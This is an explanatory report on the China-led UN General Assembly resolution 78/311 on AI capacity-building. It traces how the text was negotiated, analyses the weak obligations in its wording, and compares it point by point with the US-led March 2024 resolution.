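# The China-led UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building (July 2024)

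## Where did the resolution come from, and how was it drafted?

On 1 July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, on helping developing countries to build and use artificial intelligence (AI). China drafted it and led the negotiations. More than 140 of the UN's 193 member states co-sponsored it, including the United States, China's main rival in AI. The Assembly had adopted its first resolution on AI (78/265), which the United States led, a little over three months earlier, in March.

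Capacity-building is the UN's term for helping a country gain the skills, infrastructure, institutions and money it needs to develop and use a technology itself. Examples include training engineers, extending internet access and helping a ministry write a national AI strategy. The AI divide is the gap, between and within countries, in the ability to build, use and benefit from AI. In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the UN Secretary-General wrote that without deliberate help, countries short of resources may end up only consuming AI that others designed or supplying the resources that go into it.

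### What a General Assembly resolution is

Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly makes recommendations. *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains that member states have no legal duty to follow them and that only the Security Council can pass binding resolutions. A resolution's influence therefore depends on how seriously governments take it, so sponsors care a great deal about how many governments support the text. The Assembly adopts roughly 80 percent of its resolutions by consensus, meaning that no state asks for a vote. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, because a government may dislike parts of a text but not enough to force a vote.

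The General Assembly adopted the July resolution without a vote. In *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), China's state news agency, Xinhua, described the adoption as unanimous, "with over 140 countries saying yes", but that figure is the number of co-sponsors.

A co-sponsor is a state that formally puts its name to a draft before the Assembly adopts it. The main sponsor, which initiates and writes the text, invites other states to sign a form. According to the United Nations' procedural guide *Action Phase*, the printed draft lists only the states that signed before the main sponsor submitted it. Later signatures go into an addendum. A UN official reads those names out before the adoption, and the list closes immediately afterwards. The sponsors' names appear in the verbatim record of the meeting, not in the published resolution.

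### From Xi's initiative to a planned resolution

The Chinese position behind the resolution dates from 18 October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in his speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, the Chinese ambassador to the UN sent the initiative's full text to the Secretary-General for circulation to all members (Zhang, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

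Much of the Initiative could appear in almost any government's AI principles. It favours a "people-centered approach" and "developing AI for good", human control over AI systems, testing according to the level of risk, privacy, and safeguards against bias. Other passages are more particular to China. The Initiative calls for suppliers of AI products to respect the sovereignty and obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their "size, strength, or social system". It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is the usual UN term for sanctions that a state imposes on its own authority, and in 2023 the United States was already restricting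 the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The Initiative ends by calling for help for developing countries to close the gap in AI, and for talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

At a press conference on 7 March 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi responded to the request for help by promising that China would submit a draft resolution "in due course", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024). He described the subject in the exact words that later became the resolution's title. In the same answer, Wang attacked "small yard, high fence", American officials' term for tight controls on a short list of sensitive technologies.

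Wang spoke two weeks before the Assembly adopted the American resolution in March, so the plan cannot have been a reaction to its adoption, although press reports tended to present the Chinese text as a sequel. The plan may still have been a reaction to the US campaign for the resolution. Axios reported in *Scoop* that the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had been working since December to win China's support.

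China joined the American resolution as a co-sponsor only at the last minute, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. The printed draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development* (UN General Assembly, 2024), is dated 11 March and names 55 states, but not China. By its adoption on 21 March, the resolution had 123 co-sponsors, according to *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024).

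In May the Chinese mission in New York confirmed that it was preparing its own text. Its spokeswoman, Tao Wang, said that most developing countries had not fully benefited from AI and that the resolution would complement other countries' initiatives, but gave no further details, according to The Business Standard's *China prepares UN resolution to tap AI for good*.

### The draft that circulated in May

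Diplomats already had the details when the journalist Colum Lynch, who covers the UN for the development news site Devex, obtained a draft. He described it on 21 May in *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet* (Lynch, 2024). The draft was much more combative than the text the Assembly adopted six weeks later.

| Subject | Draft of May 2024, as Lynch described it | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
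| Human rights | No mention | Five mentions, starting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the first paragraph |
| Sovereignty | "Sovereign equality" and "non-interference in internal affairs" apply to AI; companies respect other states' sovereignty and laws | Neither phrase; general references to international law and the UN Charter |
| Sanctions | "Deep concern" about "unilateral coercive measures"; a call to refrain from unilateral trade and financial measures that could hinder AI | Concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the Charter could hinder AI |
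| Role of the UN | A "central role" in shaping a framework for AI capacity-building | An "important role" in AI capacity-building; a "central and coordinating role" in development cooperation generally |
| Open-source AI | Encouragement to scale up its use safely and reliably | Encouragement to weigh "benefits and risks" when scaling it up |

Several of the deleted passages came almost directly from the Initiative. The clause on companies respecting other states' sovereignty and legislation closely follows a sentence in the annex to Zhang's letter, and the complaint about coercive measures uses the same three words. The adopted text contains no recognizable version of the passages on sovereignty and coercive measures, or of the idea of a UN institution to govern AI. It does keep the friendlier language, including "artificial intelligence for good for all" and "people-centred", although the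 latter now describes the information society rather than AI. Xinhua's claim that the resolution "fully embodies the core principles" of the Initiative is therefore hard to accept.

Lynch also reported that in closed-door negotiations in mid-May, the US and European delegations called the draft "unbalanced" and criticized it for not mentioning human rights. The Americans said they would oppose any language that challenged their right to impose sanctions, and that they did not want the UN to have a central role in internet governance. A State Department spokesperson told Lynch that the March resolution had already dealt with capacity-building and the digital divide, with an emphasis on human rights. China had hoped to bring its text to the Assembly by the end of May, but the talks ran into the summer, as diplomats had expected.

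The wording on human rights and sanctions changed in the direction the American and European delegations had asked for. The wording on the UN's role also moved toward what the United States preferred, though the reported US objection concerned the internet, not AI training. These objections probably had a lot to do with the result, but the public record does not show who altered which words. Lynch saw one version, which may not have been the first, and other governments may have asked for the same changes.

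China gave up a lot in the negotiations, even though it could probably have won a vote on something close to the May draft. An ordinary Assembly resolution needs only a simple majority, and China often negotiates alongside the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries. But a contested vote would have made it much harder to claim the whole membership's agreement or to get American and European co-sponsors. Western countries also had a reason to settle because, according to the United Nations guide, a minority that pushes its objections to a vote risks losing the concessions it has already won. A softer text that everyone accepted was arguably better for both sides than a harsher one passed over Western opposition.

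The May draft warned that AI divides were widening and that developing countries risked being pushed further to the margins. This warning was not in dispute, and the adopted text keeps it with small but consistent softening. It changes a divide "between the North and the South" to one "between and within countries" and drops a statement that AI development was "extremely unbalanced".

### The parallel talks on the Global Digital Compact

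During these negotiations, the same governments were also bargaining over a larger text, the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology and AI that UN members adopted that September. Lynch had a 76-page compilation of governments' proposed amendments to the compact, and the Chinese ones help show what Beijing wanted from the UN in general.

China asked that states "refrain from abusing unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries' digital economies. It wanted the Compact to recognize economic development as the "primary and basic human right", and to commit states not to politicize human rights or use online rights as an excuse to interfere in one another's affairs. In another amendment, it urged governments to stamp out online "misbehaviors", including the spread of information that endangers national security. With Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Pakistan, Syria and Saudi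 Arabia, China also tried to delete a planned UN advisory service on human rights and technology. The split was unusual because Japan also wanted the service removed. In early May, Rwanda and Sweden, which were facilitating the talks, circulated a draft that left out many of China's proposals.

These amendments come from a different negotiation, so they aren't evidence of what any draft of the July resolution contained. The overlap on sanctions shows only that China was pressing the point in both negotiations at the same time. The timing irritated many delegations, who saw the American and Chinese resolutions as attempts by the two biggest powers to settle questions that all 193 members were supposed to be working out in the Compact. China told them in mid-May that its resolution was meant to complement those talks.

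### From the June draft to adoption

Xinhua reported four rounds of consultations open to member states, plus bilateral exchanges. The printed draft, also titled *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), is dated 25 June and has the same wording as the resolution adopted on 1 July, so China made any concessions before submitting the text. Negotiating before submission is normal in the plenary, the meeting of the full membership.

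The draft went to the plenary without passing through any of the Assembly's six Main Committees. This was regular procedure. China had placed it under agenda item 13, which covers follow-up to the major UN conferences on economic and social questions. The United States had used the same item for its own draft in March.

The June draft lists 28 states as sponsors. Half are African, and the rest include Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Qatar and Venezuela. None of the 28 is Western. Only four of them (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) had also been sponsors on the printed American draft in March.

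China presented the resolution in the name of a core group of 19 states, including itself. "Core group" is an informal label for the governments closest to the main sponsor. Thirteen of the 19 were listed as sponsors on the June draft. The other six were Brazil, Ethiopia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Their absence from that list says little about their support, because a state that signs the form a day late is left off however strongly it supports the text. Brazil, Singapore and the Emirates had also been early sponsors of the American draft, so China's core group included states that had backed both texts.

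Fu Cong, who had succeeded Zhang as ambassador, introduced the draft on 1 July. Fu told the Assembly that people in most countries "have not yet been able to truly access, use and benefit from AI", and that the digital divide kept widening. Fu also said China had taken on board the "reasonable views and suggestions of the broad membership". The parts of the speech that Xinhua quoted contain no more direct acknowledgement of how much the text had changed. Fu then listed the agreements that the draft reaffirmed, including the UN Charter and the 2030 Agenda, the UN's development plan. Xinhua's version of the list does not include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the draft recalls in its opening paragraph.

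The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. It was one of four resolutions adopted that day, according to the United Nations press release on the session, *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*. The other three created international days for fair play in sport, the Kiswahili language and conjoined twins.

Fu told reporters afterwards that China had launched the initiative because the gap in AI between North and South was widening, and because it wanted to underline the central role of the UN, "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". Lederer reported that Fu thanked the United States for its "positive role" in the process. Fu then raised sanctions, a subject the negotiators had taken out of the text. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. Fu called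 on Washington to lift such sanctions, citing the resolution's call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment".

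## What does the resolution say, and what does it ask states to do?

The adopted text is five pages long. A fifteen-clause preamble gives reasons and context. Fifteen numbered "operative" paragraphs then set out what the UN General Assembly wants from governments, UN bodies and others.

### What AI systems should be like

One clause of the preamble describes the kind of AI the Assembly wants. AI systems should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" throughout their life cycle, which the clause divides into eleven stages from "pre-design" to decommissioning. They should be human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive, and should fully respect human rights and international law. The clause also refers to the broader ideas of "artificial intelligence for good for all" and a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented information society".

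Little of this was new. The list of qualities matches the one in the American draft of March, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), except that it leaves out "privacy preserving", "sustainable development oriented" and "responsible". The phrase about the information society is two decades old. Delegates to the World Summit on the Information Society (2003), a UN conference in Geneva, committed themselves to building such a society, where everyone could create, use and share information. The phrase is too vague to test software against. It suited China, whose Global AI Governance Initiative also uses it, and other governments could hardly object to words they had been repeating since 2003. But negotiators cut "the sovereign equality of all States" from China's May draft, even though the Geneva declaration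 upholds that principle in the same words.

The resolution does not define any of these qualities, provide a test for them, or assign anyone to decide whether a system has them. For example, it does not specify what kind of explanation an "explainable" system must give. A doctor might want to know which part of a scan led the software to its diagnosis, while someone refused a loan wants a reason they can dispute. These are different technical problems, and a system could solve one and fail at the other.

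The clause's verb, "should", is also weak. In a report on Assembly resolutions in the Institute of International Law's *Yearbook, Vol. 61, Part I* (1985), the Polish jurist Krzysztof Skubiszewski wrote that "should", unlike "shall", rules out a legal obligation. The July text never uses "shall".

The preamble also says that states "should enjoy equal opportunities" to design, develop and use AI, "while respecting intellectual property rights". China's Initiative had referred to equal rights. The resolution's wording asks much less of the countries whose companies own the technology, because it leaves patents and trade secrets in place.

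### What the operative paragraphs cover

In paragraph 1, the UN General Assembly resolves to bridge AI and other digital divides "between and within countries" and to enhance cooperation on capacity-building. It mentions aid from richer to poorer countries, cooperation among developing countries, and "triangular" cooperation, in which a richer country or an international organization supports developing countries working together. The paragraph includes no deadline, sum of money or measure of the divides, so it would be hard to tell later whether the Assembly had succeeded.

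In paragraph 2, the Assembly encourages governments to include AI and capacity-building in their national development plans and to make the necessary investments. It also encourages the "international community" to increase financing and technical assistance for developing countries. It does not create a fund or suggest how much any donor should give.

In paragraph 4, the Assembly calls upon states to widen access to infrastructure and skills, with the aim of "universal and meaningful digital connectivity". This is a sensible priority, since a country where few people have a reliable internet connection cannot do much with AI. But the resolution never mentions computing power or chips, which is an odd gap in a text about the capacity to build AI, even if "infrastructure" is perhaps broad enough to include a data centre. The UN General Assembly draft of March at least referred to "compute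 resources".

The most concrete list is in paragraph 5, where the Assembly encourages states to increase:

- exchanges on policy, knowledge sharing and technical assistance
- training for workers, lifelong learning, and courses, seminars and workshops
- international research, including "voluntary" joint laboratories and AI capacity-building centres
- the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms"

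The paragraph addresses developed countries in particular, along with "those developing countries in a position to do so". This wording lets China act as a donor without giving up its status as a developing country. Correa (2024), in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*, counted China among the resolution's developing-country sponsors but described it as one of the most advanced countries in AI.

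Paragraph 6, on the business environment, is disputed and is discussed later in this section. Paragraph 7 covers several unrelated subjects. The Assembly encourages states to weigh benefits and risks when they expand the use of open-source AI, meaning systems that anyone may download and adapt. It wants them to counter racism and other forms of algorithmic bias, and to enable fair competition in the AI market. It also wants them to protect linguistic diversity by considering "multilingualism in their training data, particularly for the large language models". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text and tend to work worse in languages with little text online.

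The grammar of that last request is slightly off. In the March draft, "their training data" referred to AI systems' training data. The July drafters moved the phrase into a sentence about member states, so it now refers to the training data of governments, which mostly don't train large language models. The mistake is harmless, but it suggests that the drafters assembled parts of the text from earlier wording without much revision. It also leaves out the companies that choose the data.

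In paragraph 8 the Assembly encourages governments, companies, universities and others to remove barriers facing women and girls, people with disabilities, Indigenous Peoples, people in poverty and those in remote areas, among other groups.

Paragraphs 9 to 13 are largely about international organizations. The Assembly calls upon UN agencies to do research, map needs, report on progress and offer "tailored assistance" (9), and upon other international organizations and financial institutions to strengthen AI capacity in developing countries (10). Countries can draw on these resources, for instance when they write a national AI strategy (11). After a general paragraph on the UN's role in development (12), the Assembly calls upon the UN system to enhance practical cooperation, including through "voluntary and transparent" frameworks (13). Much of the structure for this work already existed.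 For example, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology, was running an AI for Good platform with 40 other UN bodies.

In paragraph 14 the Assembly looks forward to the final report of the Secretary-General's expert advisory body on AI and to the discussions of capacity-building in the Global Digital Compact. In paragraph 15 it asks the Secretary-General to report to its eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, on the "unique challenges" that developing countries face in building AI capacity, and to recommend ways of dealing with them.

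### How the wording limits the obligation

The first word of each operative paragraph is a verb that diplomats choose with care. They generally treat "calls upon" as firmer than "encourages".

| Verb | Paragraphs | Addressed to | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolves | 1 | The Assembly itself | No date, sum or measure |
| Encourages | 2, 5, 7, 8, 11 | Mainly member states | "Where appropriate", "voluntary", "on mutually agreed terms" |
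| Calls upon | 3, 4, 6 | The "international community" (3, 6) and member states (4) | No specific measures |
| Calls upon | 9, 10, 13 | UN bodies, other international organizations and lenders | "Within their respective mandates and resources" (9, 10), "voluntary" (13) |
| Supports | 12 | The United Nations | Development cooperation only |
| Looks forward to | 14 | No one in particular | "As appropriate" |
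| Requests | 15 | The Secretary-General | "Within existing resources, processes and documents" |

The Assembly only "encourages" governments to provide money, training or technology (paragraphs 2 and 5). Six paragraphs begin with the stronger "calls upon", but only one of them addresses member states by name, and it calls in very general terms for cooperation that removes obstacles.

However, a state that ignores a "calls upon" paragraph breaks no more law than one that ignores an "encourages" paragraph. In a report for the Institute of International Law, Skubiszewski accepted that such verbs express different degrees of engagement by the Assembly but called their legal effect "rather inconclusive".

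Paragraph 3 contains the resolution's only "must": states must respect international law, including the UN Charter, and human rights. This adds no new duty, because the Charter already binds every member. Skubiszewski argued that a rule that is already law stays binding when the Assembly repeats it in a recommendation.

Both times the July resolution mentions technology transfer, it attaches the phrase "mutually agreed terms", meaning that the technology's owner and the recipient must both accept the price and conditions. It also attaches "voluntary" to the laboratories. In a statement to a UN science commission, the United States (2018), in *Draft resolution on "Science, technology and innovation for development"*, disassociated itself from any language promoting technology transfer that was not clearly voluntary and on mutually agreed terms, which meant letting the text pass while formally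 rejecting that language. News reports could easily omit the qualifier. Lederer, for example, summarized the July text as promoting cooperation that included "transferring technology to developing countries".

Assembly resolutions are a mandate for the UN's own staff, according to UNITAR's *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a handbook from the UN's training institute for diplomats. This puts the Secretary-General in a different position from the member states. Paragraph 15 is therefore the closest thing in the text to an order, but the Assembly provided no money for it. The UN's advisory committee on budgets, cited in the same handbook, found that the phrase "within existing resources" harms the work it applies to and should be avoided. Paragraph 15 also adds the words "processes and documents", which probably mean that the Secretary-General could fit the findings into a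 report that was already due.

Something similar applies to the UN agencies in paragraphs 9 and 13. In *Drafting of General Assembly Resolutions on Budgetary Matters*, the UN budget official Unis Valencia Williams (2022) told diplomats that non-specific requests bring no new money and that the Secretariat carries them out as far as existing resources allow. Williams contrasted these with a decision to cut the staff travel budget by 5 percent, which leaves no room for interpretation. No paragraph of the July resolution is that specific. Williams also noted that vague language sometimes makes consensus possible, which seems to be what happened here.

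### An example: a poor country asks a rich one for help

Suppose the health ministry of a poor country asks a rich government for software that reads chest X-rays, computers to run it, and training for thirty technicians.

Paragraph 5 encourages richer countries to increase AI capacity-building help for poorer countries, with "full consideration" of what the poorer countries want. If a ministry in a poorer country asks for help, a richer government could send instructors, pay for university places or propose a joint laboratory. It could also ignore the request or refuse without explanation, and the ministry would have no UN body to complain to. Even a single online seminar would arguably follow the paragraph, which lists seminars and sets no baseline for "increase".

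The software probably belongs to a company. Under "mutually agreed terms", that company can set a price, restrict what the ministry does with the product and keep the underlying code to itself. The ministry can also decline the terms. If the computers need an export licence, the rich government can refuse one without contradicting paragraph 5.

The ministry does get some leverage, because it can quote a text that the rich government accepted and perhaps co-sponsored. Sympathetic officials in that government's aid agency can also quote it when they argue over next year's budget. For help with a national AI strategy, the ministry would do better to approach a UN agency, which at least has a mandate to assist.

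### Paragraph 12 and the role of the UN

In paragraph 12, the only operative paragraph that does not mention AI, the Assembly supports the UN "in playing a central and coordinating role in international development cooperation".

Chinese officials described the UN's role more broadly. Lederer reported that Fu Cong spoke to reporters of a central role for the UN in AI governance, meaning the making of rules for AI, but Fu was describing China's aims. The next day, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning described the resolution itself, saying that it "supports the United Nations in playing a central role" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 2, 2024*, 2024). Mao did not say in what, but the rest of her answer was about AI, so a listener would naturally assume she meant AI. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2024) wrote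 of a central role "in international cooperation", leaving out the word "development".

Paragraph 12 can reasonably be read as covering AI training and financing, because these are forms of development cooperation. It is much harder to read it as covering governance. The UN General Assembly mentions governance at the end of the preamble, where it wants developing countries to take part in "international processes and forums" on the subject. The plural leaves room for bodies outside the UN. The same clause gives the UN system "an important role" in AI capacity-building but mentions no role for it in governance. Paragraph 12 may be what remained of the May draft's "central role" for the UN in AI capacity-building, after negotiators applied the word "central" to a less contentious subject.

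### Paragraph 6 and export controls

Paragraph 6 calls on the international community to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI systems throughout their life cycle. The preamble notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI development and global cooperation. Neither passage mentions a specific country, sanction or export control.

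Still, people understandably read the two passages as aimed at Washington. The preamble clause replaced the May draft's complaint about sanctions, and Fu cited paragraph 6 against American investment rules. China maintains that such restrictions are illegitimate, and for a government that agrees, the two passages together amount to a criticism of US policy.

But these passages count against US export controls only for a reader who already considers the controls unlawful or discriminatory. The United States considers them lawful, so on its view the preamble clause does not cover them. Critics of China could also use the wording. A government could apply "actions inconsistent with international law" to state-backed theft of AI technology, and a foreign company shut out of the Chinese market could complain of a discriminatory business environment. The passage was probably acceptable to every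 government because each could assume it referred to others.

Correa, who heads the South Centre, a research organization of developing countries, quoted paragraph 6 together with the preamble's clause on open-source software and called this a crucial element of the resolution, because open models can help poorer countries build their own skills. Correa gives the text too much credit, though. The preamble only "notes" the benefits of open-source software, along with its risks, and according to UNITAR the Assembly decided in 2001 that "notes" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. Correa also credits the resolution with calling for common standards for ethical AI and for safeguards against cyberattacks, but the resolution contains neither call.

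The exclusion of military AI makes the export-control reading even harder. The preamble limits the resolution to the "non-military domain" and excludes the development or use of AI for military purposes. Washington has defended its chip controls largely by arguing that advanced chips help China's armed forces, so it could argue that the controls fall outside the resolution. Beijing could reply that the same chips mostly serve civilian companies. The resolution does not specify how it applies to technology with both military and civilian uses, which includes most AI.

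Although the resolution excludes military AI, Fu told reporters that the subject also mattered a great deal, according to Lederer. He said China was taking part in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and broadly supported a separate Assembly resolution on military AI, an idea some countries were considering.

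## How does it differ from the US-led resolution of March 2024?

The July resolution reaffirms the March one and reuses a lot of its wording. The biggest difference is that the March resolution has a long list of safeguards against harm from AI, while the July resolution has almost none.

### Where the March resolution came from

The March resolution grew out of President Joe Biden's domestic AI policy. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the US government. The order also directed the government to lead efforts abroad to build a framework for managing AI's risks and benefits. The resolution's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" comes from this order, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International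 Law.

National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said in a statement that the administration had gone to the General Assembly to have "a truly global conversation" about AI (Sullivan, 2024). The negotiations took nearly four months.

American diplomats told Axios that they had accepted comments and changes from 120 countries. Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly, a little more cautiously, that the United States had engaged with over 120 countries, according to the press release *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* (United Nations, 2024). Axios reported that developing countries asked for language on AI's threat to jobs, and on electricity and broadband as conditions for fair access. The adopted text includes the jobs language. It doesn't name electricity or broadband, and refers only to "digital infrastructure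 connectivity", so either the diplomats were paraphrasing or someone later made the wording more general.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 21 March 2024.

### What the March resolution contains

The March resolution has thirteen operative paragraphs, two fewer than the July one, but it is eight pages long instead of five. Much of the extra length is in paragraph 6, where the UN General Assembly encourages governments to promote safe AI in seventeen ways. Several of these follow a system through its life:

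- Before release, developers and others should identify, test for and reduce risks.
- After release, users and outsiders should have a way to report flaws, misuse and "artificial intelligence incidents".
- Throughout, there should be risk monitoring, security measures and protection of personal data.
- People affected by automated decisions should get notice and an explanation, and in some cases a human decision-maker or a remedy.

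The same paragraph also covers watermarks and labels for AI-generated content, copyright, and the effects of AI on labour markets. All of it is optional, because the paragraph begins with "encourages" and governments are to act "where appropriate" and in line with their own priorities.

Other paragraphs cover help for developing countries (paragraph 4), human rights (5), data (7), private companies (9) and the UN (10 and 13). The note in the American Journal of International Law describes the resolution as a set of goals and principles. The resolution creates no rules, does not start work on a treaty and proposes no form of international AI governance.

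### What the two texts share

Paragraph 1 of the March resolution makes a single commitment, "to bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". The July resolution repeats it word for word and adds a commitment to capacity-building. It also keeps the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which appears five times in the July text, including once where it cites the March resolution by title.

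Both resolutions cover only non-military AI, and each government had other places to discuss military uses. The United States, for example, was collecting signatures for its own political declaration on military AI, which 54 countries had endorsed by the time the journal published its note.

Both preambles also warn about the "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI systems, but the July warning is weaker and less specific. In March, the UN General Assembly recognized that such practices "pose risks", including wider digital divides, discrimination, damage to reliable information, interference with privacy, accidents and threats from malicious actors. In July, it recognized only that they "could pose potential risks and challenges", and it did not list any.

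*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) quotes a sentence from the July resolution as an example of how international texts on AI habitually set opportunities against risks. That sentence does so, but the rest of the resolution is mostly about opportunities.

### Point by point

The numbers in brackets are those of the operative paragraphs.

| Subject | March resolution | July resolution |
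|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To "promote safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" for sustainable development (2) | To "enhance international cooperation on capacity-building in developing countries" (1) |
| Safeguards | A long list, including testing "prior to the deployment and use" of AI (6) | "Minimizing its risks" as an aim (1); "proactive measures" against bias (7) |
| Human rights | States to "refrain from or cease" using AI that cannot comply with human rights law (5) | Rights "must be respected" (3) |
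| Data governance | States to share "best practices on data governance" (7) | Nothing |
| Regulation at home | "Domestic regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks" (6) | Nothing on regulation; AI to go into "national development plans and strategies" (2) |
| Technology transfer | "Calls upon" states to help, including by transfer "on mutually agreed terms" (4) | "Encourages" states to increase it, "on mutually agreed terms" (5) |
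| Business environment | "Recognizes the need for increased collaboration" to provide a fair one (9) | "Calls upon the international community" to provide a fair one (6) |
| Open-source AI | Research to "understand, balance and address" benefits and risks (6) | States to "consider the benefits and risks when scaling up" (7) |
| Role of the UN | "Uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on safe AI (13) | "Central and coordinating role in international development cooperation" (12) |
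| Follow-up report | None | Secretary-General to report on developing countries' challenges (15) |

### Safeguards and human rights

Suppose a welfare agency starts using AI to decide who gets benefits. The March resolution encourages the government to have the system tested first, tell claimants that software is involved, let them ask for a review and collect reports of errors. The July resolution calls for the system to be explainable and for the government to counter algorithmic bias, but it includes no guidance on how to do either. The words "privacy", "standards" and "oversight" do not appear in the July text. Neither resolution gives claimants an enforceable right, but an official writing rules for the agency could start from the March list and would find very little to use in the July resolution.

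Paragraph 5 of the March resolution contains the strongest wording on human rights in either text. In it, the UN General Assembly calls on states and, where applicable, others to "refrain from or cease" using any AI system that creates "undue risks" for people's rights or is "impossible to operate" without breaking international human rights law. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 strongly commended the paragraph in *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, and thought it important that the wording covered more than governments.

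In practice, the clause is hard to trigger, because a system that someone could in theory operate lawfully is not "impossible" to operate lawfully, and each government judges for itself which risks are "undue". China co-sponsored the March resolution even though it had issued rules in 2023 that forbid generative AI to produce, among other things, content "damaging the national image". Many human rights lawyers would say this ban conflicts with freedom of expression, but the Chinese government evidently did not think the clause required it to change anything.

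The July text has no equivalent of this clause and covers human rights only in general terms. But its preamble reaffirms the March resolution by name, so it does not weaken the earlier clause, which governments can still invoke.

### Help for developing countries

The July resolution is more detailed than the March one about how to build capacity. Its proposals include joint laboratories, AI capacity-building centres, training courses and workshops, none of which the March text mentions. It also calls on developed countries in particular to do more, and asks for a report.

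The US-led resolution is firmer on aid. The March text "calls upon" member states to assist developing countries, including by "urgently mobilizing" technology transfer, technical assistance and financing. The July text only "encourages" them to increase this support. One possible reason is that the July paragraph on technology and training puts the burden mainly on developed countries, which would probably have resisted a stronger verb. The weaker verb is still surprising, given that China presented its resolution as the one for developing countries.

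The July resolution also leaves out the effects of AI on labour markets. The March paragraph on these effects covers research into job losses and support for workers, "especially in developing countries". If Axios is right that developing countries asked for the jobs language, the July resolution, which was supposed to address their needs, omits something they had wanted a few months earlier. It does mention training workers, a narrower response to the same problem.

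### The same words about business

Fu Cong cited the phrase "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" against American investment restrictions. The phrase is also in the March resolution, which the United States had introduced and co-sponsored three months earlier.

The July resolution uses the phrase in a different context. The March resolution recognizes a need for governments, companies, civil society and researchers to work together to provide such an environment, in a paragraph mostly about the private sector and competition. The July resolution calls upon the "international community" to provide it, which sounds much more like a demand on governments. Its preamble also has a clause about "actions inconsistent with international law", which has no counterpart in the March text.

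This helps explain why the United States could accept paragraph 6, since rejecting it would have meant objecting to its own text. The phrase may still have come from another government, perhaps China, because many had suggested changes to the March draft.

### A critic of the March resolution

Munoz Tellez (2024) argued in *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the South Centre, that the March resolution recognizes some of the risks of AI, "though not sufficiently". Correa heads the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, but Munoz Tellez wrote in a personal capacity.

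A central complaint about the US-led resolution is that it treats all AI alike. Software that does one narrow job is very different from a hypothetical system much more intelligent than people, which Munoz Tellez feared could become uncontrollable. The text supports this complaint. It mentions accidents, malicious actors and, once, "advanced artificial intelligence systems", but not loss of control or catastrophe. The American government was not ignoring the subject, since Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "catastrophic risks to all of humanity" when she welcomed the resolution's adoption.

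Munoz Tellez also thought that the resolution should have promoted open research and open-source software as the best ways to reduce risk, because more people could test a system and fix its faults. This is more debatable, because although open publication helps outsiders find faults, it also gives the model to people who want to misuse it, and the developer cannot take it back. The July preamble is more favorable to open source than the March text, but in it the UN General Assembly credits open source with "spreading the benefits" of AI, not with making AI safer.

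The article's remaining criticism is that the Assembly called for action on the AI divide without proposing a way forward. The July resolution addresses a small part of this with its training courses, centres and report. By Munoz Tellez's standard, it handles risk worse than the March text because it has far fewer safeguards and, like the March text, doesn't distinguish between types of AI.

### Complement, continuation or rival?

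Fu told reporters that the two resolutions were complementary. He called the American resolution "more general" and the Chinese one "more focused on capacity-building", according to *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed* (Minlu Zhang, 2024), a report for the state-owned China Daily.

"Complementary" is a fair description, since the July resolution reaffirms the earlier one, contradicts none of it and develops one of its themes. The March text is "more general" only in the sense that it covers many more subjects, including privacy, jobs and company conduct. It is far more specific than the July text on safeguards, and even on capacity-building it has a seven-part list. Fu's description also suited China, because it made the American resolution sound like a statement of principle and the Chinese one like the practical part.

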